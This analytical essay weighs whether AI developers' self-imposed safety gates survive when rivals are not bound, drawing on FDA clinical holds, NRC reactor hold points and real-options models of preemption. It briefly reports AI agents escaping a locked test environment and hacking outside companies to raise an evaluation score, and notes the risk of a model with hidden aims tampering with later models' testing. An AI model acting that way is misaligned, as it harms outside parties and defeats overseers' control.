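# Whether staged safety gates hold when they bind only some AI developers

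## What a staged gate is and when it binds only some developers

A staged safety gate is a predetermined point in a hazardous project that the people running it may pass only after someone has accepted specified evidence of safety. Governments impose such gates on every company that tests a new drug or starts up a nuclear reactor. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have written their own gates. Suppose one of these companies is partway through building a model, and its tests suggest that the model could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The company's policy requires it to stop until it has better safeguards, but two or three rivals are building similarly capable models and have no rule that would stop them at that point. If the company stops, it may lose its customers and its lead while the world gets an equally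 dangerous model anyway, but carrying on would mean that its policy was worth little.

A *hold* is a stop that is in force at a gate, or one that someone imposes later because a new danger has appeared. *Coverage* is the set of developers that a gate binds, compared with all the developers able to do the gated work. A regulator's gate covers every applicant in the country, whereas a developer sets a *unilateral gate* for itself alone, whatever its rivals do. Where coverage is incomplete, the work can move to people or places outside it, which is called *leakage*. For example, customers might switch to a rival's model, researchers might change employers, or a company might train its next model in a country without the rule.

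Counting policies is a poor way to measure coverage. Anthropic published the first AI safety framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Many of these policies share elements such as conditions for halting development, as the model-testing nonprofit METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But each company sets its own thresholds, so all twelve may have gates while only one has a gate that covers a danger that has appeared.

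### The parts of a gate

Every gate has four parts: a trigger that stops the project, a standard of evidence, someone who decides whether the evidence meets the standard, and a consequence if it doesn't.

In an American drug trial, the trigger is the sponsor's plan to give an experimental drug to people, or a sign of danger once the trial is running. The sponsor supplies the evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the risk to the subjects is reasonable. If it is not, the agency can impose a clinical hold, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* define as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. Under the federal regulation *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, nobody may receive the drug in a study that the FDA holds before it starts. If the FDA holds a study midway, the sponsor may recruit no new subjects and should take existing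 patients off the drug, unless the FDA permits them to stay on it for their safety.

A company with a combined construction and operating licence for a new American reactor reaches a gate when it is ready to load fuel. It cannot load the fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides that the plant has passed the inspections and tests listed in the licence.

In an AI company's own policy, the company fills every part of the gate itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two triggers, capability levels named High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee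 oversees the decision. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

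Anthropic's arrangement is similar to OpenAI's. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust that helps choose the board must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add beyond what rivals' models already impose. Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations.

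So the organisation that would lose money by stopping also judges whether it has to stop. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

The standard of evidence is also less strict than in the older industries. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A reactor operator or aircraft maker can be asked for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats a safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has studied.

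Even the trigger can be hard to pin down, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same laboratory had reached the gate. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that automate AI research itself. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision specified that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

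### Where in an AI project a gate can sit

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and each error leads to a small correction. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

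Developers increasingly build models to work as agents, which issue commands and use tools over many steps. An agent can do damage long before customers have access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

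Internal use, or internal deployment, begins when a company's staff and automated systems start using a model before outsiders can. Such use is extensive at Anthropic, which disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. Anthropic's policy treats this stage as a source of danger in its own right because a model with hidden bad aims could tamper with how the company trains and tests later models.

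Public release takes two forms. Most leading American companies keep the weights on machines they control and sell access, which they can later restrict or withdraw. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and a hold imposed after that cannot recover the copies.

A gate may sit at any of these stages, and the early ones have drawn more attention during 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's safeguards into sealed environments during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release. In September, OpenAI had gone further, arguing that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then it had paused some of its own runs, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.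 The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

How much a company gives up by stopping at a gate depends on the stage. A company that stops only at release loses sales, but it can keep improving the model and using it in its own research. One that stops a training run gives up the improvement too. Outsiders also find it much harder to tell whether a rival has stopped a training run than whether it has put a product on sale. Moving the gate earlier therefore gives better protection against accidents inside the laboratory, but puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same.

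### The frontier developers in late 2026

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale and gives a rough measure of the distance between them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23) called the company's closest approach to the frontier since February.

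Gaps of this size are real but short-lived. Epoch estimates a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. But Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October, Anthropic took it alone on November 9, and by the end of that month OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top, as Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Other rankings disagree on the order. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed it first on 206 professional tasks. A leader that held at a gate for two or three months could expect to lose its place. These scores also compare only released models. OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model within days of Astra's launch, according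 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, so no developer can be sure how far along its rivals are.

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States are behind the leaders, as are several Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Meta's and xAI's models scored slightly above GPT-6 Astra on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a narrow test of tax work on which no model passed more than 11% of attempts. This result is weak evidence about general ability, but it is a reason not to define the group of frontier developers too narrowly.

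Mantell and Stewart report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, against 171 for the best closed models. The closed frontier was at about GLM-5.3's level six to seven months earlier, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Even with this lag, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input, in a controlled experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe. If the lag persists, a gate that binds only the leading closed developers provides roughly half a year before a comparable ability is free to download.

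### What it would mean for a gate to survive

Developers this close together face a collective action problem: all would be better off if everyone showed restraint, but each gains by not restraining itself. All of them might prefer everyone stopping at a dangerous point to nobody stopping. But a developer that stops alone removes only its own share of the danger and loses its customers and its lead to the others. Each can foresee this, so they all continue, even those that would rather stop. Safeguards short of a stop can also put a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, by Constantin's account, and a rival without such monitoring can use that computing for its next model. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework, on the premise that no laboratory can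 slow down alone. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has applied the same reasoning to countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

In the weakest sense, a gate survives this pressure if the rule stays in the written policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a more conditional one. The employee who led the rewrite pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. A rule can also stay in the policy because the developer has left itself room to change it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

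In a more demanding sense, a rule binds a developer if the developer follows it even when doing so is against its interests. The useful evidence for this is what developers did when they had something to lose by stopping. The text of a policy cannot settle the question, and neither can years in which no model reached the trigger.

In the most demanding sense, a gate holds if it lowers total risk even after counting how rivals respond. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so the argument is a forecast. Nobody can observe what rivals would have done without the pause, so work on this question relies heavily on economic models and the history of other industries.

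How much a gate helps when it binds only some developers probably also depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model without safeguards, so a gate that misses even one developer of such models may do little more than delay the attack. Accidents inside a laboratory are different, because a developer that stops a training run when its agents keep escaping prevents those escapes whatever its rivals do. It is unclear whether rivals would speed up enough to cancel that gain.

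## Clinical holds and reactor hold points under competition

Drug companies compete hard, and the FDA can stop one company's trial partway through while its rivals continue theirs. These holds give some idea of what a company loses when it has to stop and its rivals don't. Nuclear power has similar gates but much weaker competition, which makes it a useful comparison.

### How a clinical hold works

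Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company (the sponsor) files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. Under part 312 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR), the sponsor then waits 30 days. The trial may begin after that unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The agency can also let it begin sooner.

The grounds for a hold are specific. In a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, the FDA may impose a hold if it finds "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to the subjects. It may also do so if the doctors running the trial lack the right training, if the brochure that informs them is misleading or incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to judge the danger. The FDA may also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if it excludes men or women only because they could have children.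 In later phases, it may also hold a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its own objectives.

A sponsor cannot avoid a hold on any of these grounds by pointing out that a rival is running an equally dangerous trial. Anthropic, by contrast, lets the risk its rivals already impose count in favour of going ahead. Competing drugs make the FDA's rule stricter in the one place it considers them. The FDA may stop a study that lacks a rigorous design if another drug for the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

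Before ordering a clinical hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. The director of the division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, gives the order, by telephone if necessary, and must explain it in writing within 30 days. To get the hold lifted, the sponsor submits a "complete response" to every issue in the order. The FDA then has 30 days to answer. Congress set that deadline, as the agency explained when it amended the rule in 1998, but the trial stays stopped even if the FDA misses it. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration, but the trial stays stopped during that process too.

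Every sponsor must report to the FDA any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that its drug may have caused within seven days, and other serious unexpected reactions within 15. Competitors learn much less, because the FDA does not disclose even that an application exists unless that is already public. For biological products, which include cell therapies, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bars public disclosure of the data in the file until the FDA licenses the product, although the commissioner may release a summary of selected parts. A sponsor can therefore get a safety review without giving its data to competitors. But a competitor with a similar drug may not hear of a danger unless the sponsor or the FDA decides to tell it.

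### Who lets a reactor start

A reactor's start-up has several gates, and the operator can open some of them itself. Before a plant with a combined licence loads fuel, the operator carries out the inspections and tests in the licence, and NRC inspectors check the work. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had 398 such items. On August 3, 2022, a senior NRC official found that the unit had met them all. This was the first time the agency had cleared a reactor for start-up under this procedure, and the operator began loading fuel in October.

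After that, the operator could move from one stage to the next without a new approval. Vogtle's licence divided the rest of start-up into tests before the chain reaction, tests at very low power, and the rise to full power. The operator could begin each stage once it had notified the NRC that it had completed the previous one. Inspectors watched, and the NRC could have ordered a stop.

The NRC adds stricter hold points where it has a particular worry. In 2002 and 2003, steam dryers cracked at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois after its reactors began running above their original power. These large metal structures remove water droplets from the steam, and pieces that break loose can damage other equipment. So when the NRC allowed the Vermont Yankee plant to raise its power in 2006, it required the operator to stop at set levels on the way up, evaluate the dryer's condition and send in the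 results. The operator then had to wait until 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receiving them before raising power further.

| Gate | Who can open it | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a drug trial | The FDA, or the passing of 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Clinical hold | The FDA, usually the division director | The trial stays stopped |
| Loading fuel under a combined licence | The NRC, by a formal finding | The reactor stays empty |
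| Later start-up tests at Vogtle | The operator, by notifying the NRC | The tests may go ahead |
| Power increase at Vermont Yankee | The operator, 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receipt of its data | Power may rise |

Work needs the regulator's approval to proceed where someone has already found a danger, and also at fuel loading, which is hard to undo because a reactor becomes radioactive once it has run. Elsewhere, work can proceed unless the regulator objects, so the protection depends on officials having the time and skill to object before the deadline.

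### What Juno lost by stopping

In 2016, Juno Therapeutics of Seattle was competing with Kite Pharma and Novartis to bring the first CAR T therapy to market. In this treatment, doctors take immune cells from a cancer patient, the company engineers them to attack the cancer, and the doctors return them after a short course of chemotherapy. Juno's leading candidate, JCAR015, was in a Phase 2 trial, ROCKET, for adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, had returned or resisted treatment.

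A patient in the trial died in May 2016 of cerebral oedema, a swelling of the brain. Juno Therapeutics, the FDA and the trial's safety board reviewed the death, found confounding factors, and let the trial continue. Two more patients died of the same condition around the start of July. In *Revised Remarks from July 7, 2016 Conference Call* (2016), Juno's executives said they had paused the trial themselves after the first of these two deaths. They suspected fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug that Juno had added to the preparatory treatment that spring. About a third of the 20 or so patients had received it, including all three who died. Juno presented this analysis to the FDA on July 6, and the agency imposed a hold that day. It asked Juno to revise the consent form, investigator brochure and protocol, and to submit a copy of the presentation.

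The hold lasted six days. On July 12, Juno Therapeutics announced that the FDA had lifted it and that the trial would continue without fludarabine. On November 23, Juno stopped the trial again, this time voluntarily, after two more patients developed cerebral oedema. One had died and the company did not expect the other to recover. The trial never resumed. Juno announced that it was dropping JCAR015 in *Juno Reports Fourth Quarter and 2016 Financial Results*, published on March 1, 2017. By then it had counted five deaths from cerebral oedema in the trial.

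Juno's rivals got ahead of it, which shows that a company that stops can give its competitors an opening. Juno had hoped for approval as early as 2017, but its executives conceded on the July 2016 call that the hold put that date at risk. When Juno gave up on the drug, Kite and Novartis were about to apply for approval of their own therapies, as BioPharma Dive reported. The FDA approved Novartis's Kymriah on August 30, 2017 and Kite's Yescarta on October 18. Juno had expected its next candidate, JCAR017, to win approval as early as 2018, but the FDA did not approve it until February 2021.

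But Juno's losses came mostly from the drug's toxicity. The FDA's hold lasted six days, and Juno had stopped treating patients before the agency acted. Juno stopped the second time without being ordered to. Its chief executive said that changes to the protocol and manufacturing could have improved JCAR015, but that the company had concluded it would do better to start again with a more tightly controlled cell product. Still, Juno would have needed the FDA's agreement to restart and later to sell the drug, so it might have chosen differently without a regulator.

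Kite and Novartis also had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell anything, so neither could win by accepting a level of danger that the agency had refused to accept from Juno. The standard still left room for judgement. In May 2017, Kite disclosed that a patient in its own lymphoma trial had died of cerebral oedema, and the FDA let that trial continue. That decision may be consistent with the hold on Juno, because a single death in a larger trial is weaker evidence of a dangerous product than a cluster in a small one, but a sponsor on hold could easily have thought the difference unfair.

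Investors did not treat the July hold as good news for Kite either. Juno's shares fell 32% the day after the call, wiping out $1.4 billion of its value, and Kite's fell about 7%, according to BioCentury's *Investors dump Juno on clinical hold* (2016). Investors probably worried that the danger, or the FDA's reaction to it, would spread to all CAR T therapies. A bank analyst on Juno's call asked whether the agency might investigate the whole class. Juno's chief medical officer replied that the FDA had a database of toxicities across CAR T trials, which companies joined voluntarily. The agency had already used it to tell Juno about at least one other case of cerebral oedema. One advantage of a common regulator over separate company policies is that it can compare dangers across competitors that keep their data from each other.

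The FDA's review did not save the two patients who fell ill in November. The agency had accepted Juno's theory about fludarabine within a week, but the theory was incomplete at best, since these patients received JCAR015 under the revised protocol. Juno later linked the toxicity to very rapid multiplication of the engineered cells, which had several causes besides intense chemotherapy. A longer hold might have revealed this, but it would have kept the treatment from patients who had few other options.

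### Why reactor operators race less

A reactor operator that stops at a gate loses a lot of money but rarely its customers. Georgia Power, the largest owner of the new Vogtle units, is a monopoly supplier to most of its customers. The state's utility regulator decides which costs it may recover through their bills and what return it may earn. The units entered service about seven years late, and the regulator cut the company's return because of the delays, so its shareholders did pay. But no rival could use those years to sign up Georgia's households.

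Other American reactors sell into competitive wholesale markets, where a stopped plant earns nothing and other generators sell more. The loss ends when the plant restarts, because electricity is interchangeable and buyers have no reason to stay with whoever replaced it. Local demand and transmission lines also limit which plants compete. A company that finishes a reactor a year before one in another state gets a year of revenue and usually little else. Going first may even hurt it, because later builders can learn from its mistakes.

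Governments can reward speed where the market doesn't. In 2005, Congress offered a tax credit for a limited amount of new nuclear capacity that entered service before 2021. In 2018, after it became clear that the new reactors at Vogtle would miss that date, Congress removed the deadline, which took away one reason to hurry through the tests.

Even without a race, the cost of stopping can influence the people who enforce a gate. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracks like those at other plants, and they drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. They then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The inspection after the shutdown revealed that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the staff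 had agreed to the later date in large part to reduce the owner's financial losses. The NRC then kept the plant shut until March 2004. This cost the owner roughly $600 million, but the owner survived and kept the plant.

### Early drug trials move abroad

Drug companies can also respond to a demanding gate by starting trials in another country, and American rules make this fairly easy. A company can export an experimental drug for trials in Australia, Canada, the European Union and several other places without an IND if it meets certain conditions. It can ship the drug to most other countries after certifying that the trial will meet ethical and legal standards. The FDA will accept the results in support of a later application if it can inspect the site and the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee.

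Drug developers have long run trials outside the United States. In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, reported that more than half of all trial sites were abroad and that 80% of applications to market a drug contained foreign data, according to the law firm Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). More recently, the concern has been Phase 1 trials, the earliest stage. China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, according to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), and in 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials of all phases, 39% of the world total. In April 2026, Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said four times as many Phase 1 trials were starting in China as in the United States.

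These numbers exaggerate leakage in the strict sense, because many of the Chinese trials test Chinese companies' drugs on Chinese patients and would never have taken place in the United States. Western spending in China is a better sign of leakage. HHS reports that global companies spent more than $137 billion in 2025 on licences for drugs and other assets based in China. Some of that spending would have happened whatever the American rules were, because Chinese laboratories now produce good drug candidates.

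Australia is a clearer case of a lighter gate attracting foreign sponsors. A local ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor notifies the national regulator, so a trial can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor completes its plan. In a policy brief, the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2026) also credits a large tax incentive, moderate costs, reliable hospitals and a "remarkable safety record". The approval procedure is therefore only one of several reasons for sponsors to go there.

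The larger delays come before and after the FDA's 30-day wait, which HHS describes as comparable to the waits in China and Australia. Companies that ask the FDA for a meeting before they file take an average of 380 days from that request to file their application. Ethics review and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months after the 30 days. The gate does cause some of the early delay. Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for biological products, argued in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that unclear guidance leaves companies guessing what the FDA wants, and that they send in too much data because they fear a hold. HHS gives the example of companies that file more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps, when they need only enough to cover the length of the trial. A vague standard can evidently drive work away even if the regulator rarely blocks a trial. AI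 faces the same risk, because developers cannot yet specify what evidence would be enough.

In November 2025, the FDA proposed higher fees for drug programmes that had not run Phase 1 trials in the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. The industry resisted. By April 2026, negotiators had replaced a $10 million penalty for first trials overseas with a $2 million discount for those at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The FDA later proposed halving the application fee for a drug with at least one American Phase 1 trial begun after October 1, 2027, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*. These fees can take effect only if Congress renews the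 law governing them.

The FDA is also making the American gate easier to pass. Under the TrialBlazer plan of June 2026, it is clarifying which manufacturing data a Phase 1 trial needs, and in some cases will accept toxicity studies in one animal species where it used to expect two. HHS hopes companies can save six to 12 months. In September, the FDA (2026) opened applications for a pilot that pairs drug companies with outside research institutions, such as university hospitals, which help prepare and check an application. The FDA reviews the parts of the application as they arrive, but the 30-day clock starts only when the last part is in, and the FDA can still impose a hold. The first applications should arrive in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), so the pilot has produced no results yet.

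It is unclear whether this makes the gate weaker. HHS says the data it no longer wants did not protect anyone. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the reforms, cites Australia as evidence that trials can start sooner and cost less without becoming more dangerous. They may well be right, since regulators who face no competition have little reason to look for requirements they could drop. But HHS began looking because trials were leaving the United States, and that pressure would have existed even if every requirement had been worth keeping.

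### The Department of Energy's reactor pilot

Leakage can happen within a country if a company can choose between regulators. The NRC licenses commercial reactors in the United States, but the Department of Energy can authorise test reactors under its own powers. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed for three new reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, through the department's programme by July 4, 2026.

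Companies met the July 4 goal with a few days to spare. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline*, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory on June 4, and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed in Utah on June 18, the first of these reactors to do so outside a national laboratory. Deployable Energy's Unity was third, on June 30, and Aalo Atomics' reactor was fourth, also before July 4. Oklo's test reactor in Texas was fifth, on August 5, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

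Reactor developers clearly can race when someone offers them a deadline and a prize. Valar's founder boasted that its site had been empty nine months earlier. The speed does not prove that anyone neglected safety, because the reactors are tiny compared with a commercial power station and would hold far less radioactive material. But the department was trying to meet a presidential deadline while its own staff judged whether the reactors were ready to start. The staff checked the companies' safety documents and raised issues to resolve before anyone recommended the documents to a departmental official for approval. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and created the NRC, largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

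The reactors have also demonstrated less than the announcements suggest. When Mark-0 started, the Department of Energy (2026) said the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". It was a zero-power test, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test checks the physics of the core and cannot show whether the cooling system would remove enough heat at full power or after a fault.

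The department's approval does not allow any of the five to sell electricity commercially. Antares expects to generate power in 2027 and to install reactors at military bases in 2028. Several developers planned to begin applying to the NRC later in 2026, and the administration hopes that the test data will speed up their licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. In another 2025 order, the president told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the energy or defence departments have tested. The pilot therefore resembles a first drug trial in Australia, in that the developer passes an easier gate early and then brings the results back to the regulator that controls the main market. How much protection remains depends on whether the NRC examines those results as sceptically as it would have examined its own.

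### What keeps these gates standing

Control of the market is the strongest support for these gates. A drug company can run its first trials in Sydney or Shanghai, but it cannot sell the drug in the United States, the world's most profitable market, without the FDA's approval. The FDA can refuse data from a badly run foreign study, and sponsors know this when they design one, so the agency influences even trials it never authorised. Participants in those early trials still depend on the foreign regulator for their safety. An AI developer's own policy has no comparable influence over competitors, because the developer can keep only its own model off the market.

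The person who decides also works for an organisation that doesn't profit from the project. Davis-Besse and the reactor pilot show that this independence can weaken when officials worry about a company's losses or answer to a politician with a deadline. Even then, the officials are much more independent than the company's own chief executive would be. Their independence also makes a stop easier for the company to accept, because managers can tell investors that they had no choice and that the agency would treat a competitor the same way.

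Liability gives companies a further reason to respect a gate, and in nuclear power it also gives them a reason to care whether their competitors do. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator carries private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than the insurance covers, all the operators of large American reactors must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. An operator that hurries through a safety test therefore puts its competitors' money at risk. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Drug companies have no such pool, but they can face lawsuits from injured patients and from investors. Juno's shareholders sued over its failure to disclose the May 2016 death, and the company settled.

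Coming first also matters less in these industries than talk of a race suggests. Juno lost its lead and its main product, but the drug company Celgene still agreed to buy it for about $9 billion in January 2018, five months after Gilead agreed to buy Kite for about $11.9 billion. Patents and differences between patients leave room for a later therapy. Kymriah was first approved for leukaemia patients up to the age of 25, and Kite's Yescarta for adults with lymphoma. Older adults with the leukaemia that JCAR015 was meant to treat had no approved CAR T therapy until October 2021, when Kite won approval for one. A lead in AI may be worth more, because a company can use its best model to help build the next one.

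## Models of waiting when a rival can move first

A gate makes a developer wait until it knows more. Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1980s, mostly for companies deciding when to build a plant or enter a market, and have calculated how much of that value remains when a rival can move first. The *option value of waiting* is their term for what an investor gains by delaying an irreversible step. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from acting first.

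### When a lone investor should act

Suppose a company can pay $100 million for a plant that it could never resell. The present value of the plant's future profits, V, rises and falls unpredictably. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) showed that building as soon as V exceeds the cost can be much too early, and that under reasonable assumptions the company should wait until V is twice the cost. Economists call this approach real options, because the right to build resembles a financial option to buy a share. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* became the standard account of it.

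The company should invest once V reaches a trigger, V\*:

V\* = βI/(β − 1)

Here I is the irreversible cost, and β is the positive root of this equation:

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate, α is the expected growth rate of V, and σ is the volatility of V, roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. With no expected growth, an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2. The trigger is then twice the cost, or $200 million.

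The number β determines how heavily to discount a payoff that arrives only when V reaches some target. A dollar payable at that moment is worth (V/target)^β today (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022, *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*). Suppose β is 2 and V is now $120 million. Building at once earns $20 million. A plan to build at $200 million earns $100 million if V ever gets there, so the plan is worth 0.6² × 100, or $36 million, today. A plan to build at either $150 million or $300 million would be worth only $32 million.

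Waiting is worthwhile here even though V has no tendency to grow, because the company can drop the project if V falls. More uncertainty justifies a longer wait. At 40% volatility, the trigger would be about 3.7 times the cost. *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) reports that the trigger in Dixit and Pindyck's simulations is two to three times the level that would justify a reversible investment.

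### How a rival brings the first entry forward

The simplest way to add competition is to suppose that a rival may arrive at random and take the opportunity away. The survey *Strategic investment under uncertainty* treats this as the risk of a sudden drop in profitability, and that risk is a reason to invest earlier. If the risk is about 10% a year, the trigger in the example falls from 2 times the cost to about 1.46 times. But this model doesn't explain why the rival enters when it does.

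*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) treats the timing of both firms' adoption as a single game. This original version has no uncertainty, and the firms have a reason to wait because the cost of adoption falls over time, as Steg notes in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015). In the real-options version, the reason to wait is that the market is uncertain.

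Suppose two identical firms can each enter a new market for $100 million. A firm that has the market to itself earns Y million dollars a year, and two firms earn Y/2 each. Y has the same growth and volatility as V above. At 4% interest, a permanent profit of Y a year is worth Y/0.04, or 25Y. A firm with no possible rival therefore enters when 25Y reaches 200, at Y = 8.

With a rival, the calculation starts with the firm that enters second. Once the first firm has entered, the second can earn only Y/2, which is worth 12.5Y. No other firm can enter before it, so it faces the lone investor's problem and enters when 12.5Y reaches 200, at Y = 16. It then gains 100 after paying its cost. Before Y reaches 16, the right to enter second is worth 100 × (Y/16)².

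The leader pays 100 and receives 25Y, but loses half the market when Y reaches 16. That half will then be worth 200, which has a present value of 200 × (Y/16)². Leading is therefore worth 25Y − 100 − 200 × (Y/16)².

| Yearly profit Y when the first firm enters ($ million) | Value of leading ($ million) | Value of following ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12.5 | 6.3 |
| 5.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 50 | 25 |
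| 12 | 87.5 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose both firms plan to enter at Y = 8. Whichever enters first will have $50 million and the other $25 million, so each would rather enter slightly earlier, at 7.9. But then the other would prefer 7.8. This continues until leading is worth no more than following, which requires 25Y − 100 = 300 × (Y/16)². The smaller solution is Y = 5.33. One firm enters there and the other waits until 16. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) uses the term "preemption region" for the range between 5.33 and 16, where each firm would rather lead than follow.

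The race costs the firms a lot. If Y is now 4 and the firms could agree on who goes first, the leader would still wait until Y reached 8. The leader's position would be worth $12.5 million and the follower's $6.25 million. In the race, each firm's position is worth $6.25 million, so leading no longer has any advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation. Early entry can also be a mistake. When Y is 5.33, there is a one-in-three chance that it will never reach 8, in which case a lone firm would never have entered.

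### More firms and a smaller premium

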